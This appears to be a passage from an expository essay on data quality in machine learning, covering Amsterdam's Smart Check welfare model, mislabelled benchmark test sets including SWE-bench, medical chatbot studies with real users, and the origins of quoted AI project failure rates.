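Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He says the city had treated Smart Check as an experiment that might fail, and in that sense it worked, because the city found the faults after 1,600 applications and stopped. But it could have found most of them without putting anyone at risk. A silent trial of the reweighted model on new applications would have shown that it flagged too many people.

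Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided the harder question when it went back to its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Berkers and Chen have a good case on bias, but the model also flagged more people for investigation without finding errors at a better rate, which was reason enough to stop it.

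Others think the city should never have tried. De Zwart calls the project "fundamentally a bad idea", partly because he doubts that past data can predict what a person will do. Amnesty International (2023) wrote in a briefing that developing such systems without bias is practically impossible. It now wants a ban on government risk profiling, and wants agencies to stop the practice in the meantime, according to Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials. Amsterdam's failure only modestly supports the claim that no data could work, since the city used 3,400 records of people its staff already suspected.

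Better data would have to include people whom nobody suspects. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, which advises on repeat checks of welfare recipients in Rotterdam, recommends combining profiling with random samples. Amsterdam planned something similar after Smart Check. A 2024 draft letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announces a pilot that adds random checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role.

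If the Participation Council's 3% figure is right, checking 1,000 random applicants would uncover about 30 cases of fraud and put 970 honest people through an investigation. Thirty cases would give a rough idea of how much fraud caseworkers miss, but would be too few to train a good model.

De Zwart suggested that the city build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would lack labels too, because the city has no applications from people who never applied. But someone wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

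## Wrong labels in standard test sets

Amsterdam scored its model against a label that its staff could interpret in different ways. Researchers who compare general-purpose models mostly use benchmarks, which are public test sets whose labels they treat as correct. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers rely on those scores to choose between models. But people and programs produce test labels in much the same way as training labels, and make the same kinds of mistakes.

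### Where the labels come from

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) studied ten of the most-cited datasets and described how their builders had labelled them. The cheapest method is to reuse existing data. IMDB, a collection of film reviews, labels a review positive if its writer gave the film at least 7 out of 10, and negative if the writer gave it 4 or fewer. A reviewer who praises a film but clicks on a low score by mistake creates a wrong label.

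ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its builders searched the web for each category's name, then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether each picture contained the object. Workers could accept pictures with several objects, so a photograph of a cat on a sofa could be labelled "sofa", and a model that answered "cat" would be marked wrong.

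Test-set builders hire specialists to label harder material, but specialists also make mistakes and disagree. For software, builders often use automatic tests, which run a proposed solution and check what it does. A test can be strict enough to reject correct code or lenient enough to accept wrong code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a project that added many more tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found that the original tests had accepted wrong solutions.

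### Mistakes and disagreement

Two competent people can give the same item different labels without either being wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason. To tell errors from real disagreement, the researchers asked annotators to explain each label, then to judge whether each explanation supported its label.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

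κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 X-rays, each reports pneumonia in 50, and they agree on 80. If they had guessed at those rates, they would have agreed on 50 on average, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for more than two people.

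Experts often agree poorly with each other. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow, who had each rated the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale. The consultants' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.383. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on patients from another dataset, where the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. Taking a majority vote of the consultants' labels, the standard way to settle such differences, consistently produced worse models than the best alternative.

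Medical training reduces disagreement but does not remove it. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, emergency specialists who read the same heart tracings had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.399, compared with 0.086 for junior doctors.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants gave identical ratings in 91.7% of cases, yet their kappa was −0.028. If the two doctors above had each reported pneumonia in only five patients, with no patient in common, they would have agreed on 90 of the 100 X-rays. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa would be about −0.05.

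### Errors in ten well-known test sets

Rechecking every label was impractical, so Northcutt and colleagues used a model to find suspicious ones. The model gives each item a probability for every category. If a picture labelled "cheetah" gets a probability for "tiger" at least as high as the average for pictures labelled "tiger", the method counts it as a likely tiger. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong in total. The method then flags that many items, starting with those where the probability of another category exceeds that of the given label by the most.

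Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged item and chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the original label, the researchers counted it as an error. In the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample. These are five of the ten:

| Test set | Contents | Flagged items checked | Found wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
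| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.1% |

About half of the flagged labels were wrong, and the average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. That rate counts only errors among the flagged items, because nobody had checked the rest. When experts looked at 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found a problem with 16%, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ImageNet's real error rate was closer to 20%. But in more than half of those cases the existing label and the suggested alternative both fitted the picture, as when a cat is sitting on a sofa. Based on the experts' figures, roughly 9% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong and another 10% are right but incomplete.

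When the researchers scored 34 published models against corrected labels, the ranking on ImageNet as a whole was largely unchanged, although the study's title suggests that these errors upset it. The ranking reversed only on the 1,428 mislabelled pictures for which workers agreed on a better label. On these pictures, NASNet, a large network, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. NASNet had reproduced the wrong label 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.5% for ResNet-18. The likely reason is that the same process had produced the training labels, and larger models learn more of its patterns, including its mistakes.

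Northcutt and colleagues also estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the mid-sized ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%. The 9% figure looks too low. ResNet-50 is about six points more accurate on ImageNet overall, and ResNet-18 leads by about nine points on the mislabelled pictures, so those pictures would have to make up roughly 40% of the test before ResNet-18 moved ahead.

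### How 3% of wrong labels can reorder two models

Wrong labels matter more when models are close. Take an invented test of 1,000 animal photographs, in which the labellers called 30 coyotes "wolves". Model A learned this habit from training labels made by the same people. Model B mostly did not:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 970 properly labelled photos | 873 | 868 |
| Answered "wolf" for the 30 coyotes | 15 | 3 |
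| Answered "coyote" for the 30 coyotes | 12 | 24 |
| Score with the original labels | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| Score with the corrected labels | 88.5% | 89.2% |

Model A gets five more of the correctly labelled photos right, but Model B recognises 12 more of the mislabelled coyotes, so B is ahead once the labels are corrected. If A's lead on the correctly labelled photos had been more than 30, correcting the 30 wrong labels could not have put B ahead. This is why a 3% error rate seldom matters when one model is ten points better than another. But the leading models on a popular benchmark are often within a point or two of each other, so label errors can change which one ranks first.

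### Rankings that did change

Error rates are much higher in some newer tests. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two tests that ask a model to turn an ordinary question into SQL, the language used to query databases. An AI agent examined each example, and database specialists made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in one test and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in the other. One question asked which schools had the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official answer also counted kindergarten. Some of the examples counted as errors were ambiguous questions with more than one reasonable answer.

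Jin and Zhu then took 100 random questions from the larger collection behind the first test, corrected the 48 that needed it, and re-scored 16 systems. The system in seventh place rose from 62% to 81% and tied for first, while the leader dropped to seventh. Each question is worth a full percentage point, so the exact positions are not reliable. But the small sample does not explain the reshuffle, because the ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions was close to the ranking on the full set (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is identical). After the corrections, the correlation with the full-set ranking was 0.32.

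Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions affected only the explanation, which does not count towards the score. Most models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, but the seven models with published results stayed in the same order, except that a tie was broken. The researchers, who work for the AI developer Alibaba, used language models to help find and repair faulty questions. That may have favoured answers that models tend to give, and so exaggerated the gains.

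Other audits show that errors spread and are hard to count. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, by hand and against the original source where possible. *Jais 3* (2026) cites its estimate that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that later benchmarks copy questions from earlier ones along with their errors, a small data cascade. It flagged questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, and 81% of these were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

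The number of errors found also depends on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a set of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the answer they preferred. One AI model confirmed 191 errors in the test portion. At least two of three models from different companies agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

Researchers can also blame too much on bad labels. If a model gets 95% on an easy test, some of the remaining 5% may be the model's own mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the best models of the time still failed some primary-school word problems.

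### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a test of software repair released in 2023, is the most prominent benchmark to lose its standing. It uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests determine the score. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken.

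OpenAI knew that some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported their models' scores on it in almost every major release. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

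OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem:

| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that the report never mentions | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the report never asks for | 26 | 18.8% |
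| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| All faulty problems | 82 | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the bug report. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails the tests. In another problem, the original repair fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the report describes only one.

The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model with no inside knowledge and no lucky guesses could score at most 83.6%. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with. Problems whose tests accept wrong code would mostly be among the other 362. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites research showing that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests behave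 differently from the official repair.

The second fault was leakage, because the problems come from public code that AI companies also use for training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question models from three companies about each problem. In some cases, each could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the problem. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

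Overly strict tests lower the score and leakage raises it, so an 80% score could be too high or too low. Leakage also makes the strict tests a worse measure, because a model that has memorized the official fix can reproduce the names the hidden tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had the same problem. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, criticised the recommendation. Someone who had audited the whole benchmark later replied that 15 to 24% of its problems were unsolvable. In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review followed by a researcher's judgement found 200 of the 731 public problems (27.4%) broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

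The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. They were failing fewer than 20% of the problems, so they must have been passing some of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete work explain part of this, and the engineers gave that as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems. About 25% of all problems were broken in other ways. That is more than the models were failing, so they must have passed some of these by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

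In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish the results of an audit and a leakage check, along with a second score on the cleaned-up problems.

### Why training tolerates random errors

Wrong labels in training data often do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images to a training set for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. A network trained on the mixture still identified 91% of new digits correctly.

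Training works despite the wrong labels because the errors are random and spread evenly over the wrong digits. Of every 101 labels, one is certainly correct and about ten more are correct by chance. The other 90 are spread over nine wrong digits, about ten each. The right digit is still the most common label by a small margin, and with enough examples a network can learn it. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with K categories and unlimited data, some networks can learn the best possible rule as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and 89% of the labels in the experiment were wrong.

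The network needed more clean labels as the proportion of random labels rose. With ten random labels for each clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

Systematic errors do not cancel out. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the wrong labels towards one digit, the network performed well until the wrong digit was about as common as the right one, then its performance fell sharply. A label such as hospital cost is wrong in a consistent direction, so adding more records does not help.

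Wrong answers in training data can harm language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times and gets a reward when its answer matches the one on file. Earlier work reported that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. After they removed the correct answers, about 16% of the data, training on the rest gave results 8 to 10% worse than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the right format.

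Real human errors in training data also reduced accuracy. Researchers corrected 372 of 600 text-to-SQL training examples, and models trained on the originals were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

Averaging does not protect a test set in the same way, because every wrong label counts a correct answer as an error. If 10% of the labels in a ten-category test are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 85.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 93% scores about 83.8%. Both scores are about nine points too low, but the better model is still ahead. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that a test set with wrong labels can still be used to pick the right model if the chance of an error depends only on the item's true category.

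Real errors also tend to depend on the item, since people mislabel blurred pictures more often than clear ones. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) simulated errors of this kind in 40% of the labels of an image dataset. One model scored 45.9% against the faulty labels and 69.9% against the clean ones. A second model scored higher than the first against the faulty labels but lower against the clean ones, so anyone who had only the faulty labels would have chosen the worse model.

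## Medical advice from chatbots: exam scores and real users

Most of the teams described so far trained a model for one job, on data they had chosen. Chatbots run on large language models, which a few companies train on huge amounts of text and everyone else uses as they are, so no project team can mislabel the training data or split it badly. Someone still has to judge whether the model is good enough for the job. In medicine the usual test is a set of exam questions, and language models now do about as well on them as people who pass the American licensing exam. But exam questions are quite unlike what a worried person types into a chat window, even if every answer in the test set is correct.

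### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. They chose from five levels, from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed levels, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

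Participants read one or two scenarios, imagined themselves as the patient, and said which service they needed and which conditions they had considered. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list.

The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o (from OpenAI), Llama 3 (which anyone can download) or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

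| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

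The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, participants were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The control group did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of a correct answer. If chatbot users were right a third of the time, the control group was right about 47% of the time.

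The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so some of them may not have tried very hard. That could explain part of the gap between the models alone and the people using them, but it can't easily explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, who had the same task and pay.

### Where the right answers got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario and in 69% when they had only what a user told them. Fewer than 34.5% of users then gave a relevant condition as their answer. So the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

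To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was or how often it came back. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

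The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British user part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the second got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, the classic sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. The first person's message was still alarming enough that a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

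Users also had trouble with the answers they got. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% were right, which is barely better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. Two people trusted the chatbot because it seemed human, and one remarked on how confident it sounded. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies.

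### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some of these comparisons are unreliable because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeds around the brain, but the gap is too large to be noise.

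The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real people. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

If simulated patients were a good stand-in for real people, people would score about 10 points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For the level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are well below 10 points.

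### Which part is a data fault

The fall from 95% to 69% is mostly due to a data problem, distribution shift. Doctors wrote complete descriptions for the test, but real users included only what they thought worth mentioning. A test set of real users' messages would have revealed the problem.

Scoring the model's reply to each message would not be enough, because some messages don't include the information needed to choose the right answer. Suppose 100 people write that their stomach hurts after dinner, and 80 have indigestion and 20 have gallstones. A model that has to answer at once should pick indigestion, which is right 80% of the time but misses every case of gallstones. Now suppose the model can first ask whether the pain is under the right ribs, and 18 of the people with gallstones and eight of the others say yes. If it answers gallstones for those 26 people and indigestion for the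 rest, it is right for 90 people and finds 18 of the 20 gallstones cases. Exam questions always include the location of the pain, so they can't measure whether a model would ask about it.

The fall from 69% to under 34.5% happened after the model had mentioned a correct condition, so it is not a data fault. Even with a better test set, a test that scores only what the model writes would not detect this loss, so the researchers had to look at what people decided afterwards. The models still contributed to the loss by mixing the right condition with wrong ones and leaving users to choose. Bean told The Star that the burden should not necessarily fall on users.

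### Newer models

The three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with people and newer models. The 2026 studies use written cases or scripted patients, so they cannot confirm or overturn the main result, though some are relevant to its causes.

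For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague, misspelled opening messages in July 2026 to the OpenAI model then used for chat, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tried four cases on each model, and in nine of the 12 conversations the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, a diabetic who had skipped insulin opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and none of the models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines.

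A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the nine to zero, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it got the crucial fact from the patient. Four cases, each run once, are enough to show that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

The results on urgency are also poor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service on 60 cases written by clinicians. The service rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Hua and colleagues add that in borderline cases the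 advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, if the text included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that tests of this kind cause part of the failure they measure, because they make the model answer with a single letter and don't let it ask questions. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the 56% that the models in Bean's study averaged on level of care when tested alone, since they too had to pick one of five options without asking questions. It does not apply to the main experiment, where people could send as many messages as they liked.

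*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* benchmarked three recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency.

Another weakness of written cases, including those in Bean's experiment, is that participants don't have the symptoms described. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that researchers should instead recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they occur. Someone with a real pain knows where it hurts without having to remember a written description, but may also be frightened or in a hurry.

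### A model that checks clinicians

The evidence is more encouraging when trained staff use the model. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the record of each visit as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one came with advice, and a red alert stayed on screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

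*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran in the background without showing alerts. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated a sample of the records. After a first month of settling in, the group with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

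OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians also saw only the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will improve the record even if the care stays the same. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a small difference that could be due to chance.

A randomised trial of the same tool at 16 Penda clinics followed almost at once. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as symptoms that had not cleared up or an unplanned trip to hospital. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

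After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The researchers had planned the trial around a halving of failures, and estimate that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. But expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans.

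The trial may also have understated the benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so if Penda's clinicians were assigned afresh, many in the control group had been using the tool until that week. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged.

### Users, inputs and roll-out

| | Oxford experiment | Penda study, 2025 | Penda trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
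| Who used the model | Members of the public | Clinical officers | Clinical officers |
| What the model read | Whatever the user typed | The clinic's record of the visit | The clinic's record of the visit |
| When it responded | When asked | Automatically | Automatically |
| Help for users | Instructions only | Training, coaching, personal feedback | No added incentives |
| Result | No better than the control group | Fewer errors in the records | Better records, no clear change in treatment failures |

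All three studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. At Penda, a trained person had already asked the questions, taken the patient's temperature and written the answers down in medical language. The clinician had usually reached a decision too, so the model only had to spot a problem with it. Penda's staff also adjusted the tool using live records, for example to stop it recommending tests that the clinics did not offer.

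The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most, but the roll-out had a visible effect within Penda. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Like the Oxford participants, they often did not use the good advice on their screens. Penda then sped up the software, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. After that, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower than in the other group during the first month and 13% lower afterwards. Penda improved the software and the coaching at around the same time, so the gain can't be credited to either alone.

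## How many projects fail, and how much of it is due to data

Most of the cases so far came to light because somebody looked into a project that had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often machine learning projects fail or how often data is the reason. None of the four widely quoted figures for how often projects fail (80%, 85%, 87% and 95%) is a measured failure rate.

### Where the 80%, 85% and 87% came from

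The 80% failure rate is usually attributed to RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) states that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND took those estimates from others, and for its own research interviewed people about why projects fail. A trade blog dropped the qualification in a summary headed *AI Apocalypse*, which credited RAND with the finding that 80% of projects "crash and burn".

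Such estimates were already common. *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022) mentioned unnamed surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. The article was an interview with Arijit Sengupta, whose company sells software that lets businesses build models without relying on data scientists.

The 85% figure comes from a forecast. According to the International Institute for Analytics, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2018 that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams. A project can produce some wrong results and still be worth having, so this was not a forecast of how many would fail. Gartner (2018) had also found that only 4% of chief information officers had put AI into use, so there were few working projects to count at the time.

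Later that year the same firm published a much more positive result, which few people repeat. Gartner's *Survey Finds 70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018) covered 307 organisations, about 70% of which called their AI projects very or extremely successful. That number is no more reliable as a success rate, because the survey included only organisations that were still using or piloting AI, and they rated their own projects.

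The 87% failure figure has the weakest origin. Thinkpieces' *Confronting the tension between executive pressure for AI integration timelines*, a compilation of survey results, traces it to a 2017 guest article in which the writer claimed, without a source, that 13% of data projects reach completion. An IBM executive repeated the claim at a conference in 2019, and it then appeared in a sponsored article as 87% of projects never reaching production.

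### The 95% from MIT

The newest of the four estimates, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT's Project NANDA, which develops software that lets AI agents work together. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) links the estimate to a sharp fall in technology stocks in the week it spread.

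The 95% figure concerns generative AI tools built for a specific business task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, as Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, pointed out in a detailed critique. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same study found that 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them, which is 80% of those that ran a pilot.

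Even the one-in-four figure is uncertain. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin infers, about ten organisations ran pilots and two or three succeeded. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The figure also counts organisations rather than pilots, so a company that succeeded with one of its twenty pilots counts the same as a company that succeeded with its only pilot. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched and how many were running at scale, but Challapally and colleagues did not publish the totals.

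The report also defines success in two ways. In one place it means that users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and in the appendix it means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets. Wiblin considers the first definition a very high bar and says that a quarter of custom tools quickly turned a profit. That claim overstates their success, because a user's report of higher productivity would have been enough to meet the definition.

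Other numbers in the study are inconsistent too. Challapally and colleagues say that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools built in-house. If so, the overall success rate must be between 33% and 67%, which rules out 25%. Their table labels the same numbers as shares of all deployments, in which case they don't show which approach works better.

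The study concluded that tools fail mainly because they do not learn or remember, and named NANDA among the technologies that would help. According to Wiblin, all four researchers were developing or selling systems of this kind and did not disclose this conflict of interest. They may still be right about why tools fail, but the 95% figure is not evidence for their explanation.

### Surveys with known samples

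Several later surveys at least say who answered. These figures come from Thinkpieces, which calls for some caution because it wrongly gives the NANDA study's sample as 150 interviews and 350 questionnaires. Wiblin traces the error to a magazine article.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May 2024 | 644 people | 48% of AI projects reach production |
| S&P Global, 2025 | 1,006 IT and business staff | 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier |
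| Informatica, 2025 | 600 heads of data | 43% name data quality and readiness as a top obstacle |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives | 56% have seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI |
| Pertama Partners, February 2026 | About 2,400 company projects, plus other firms' reports | 54% success where goals were clear before approval, 12% elsewhere |
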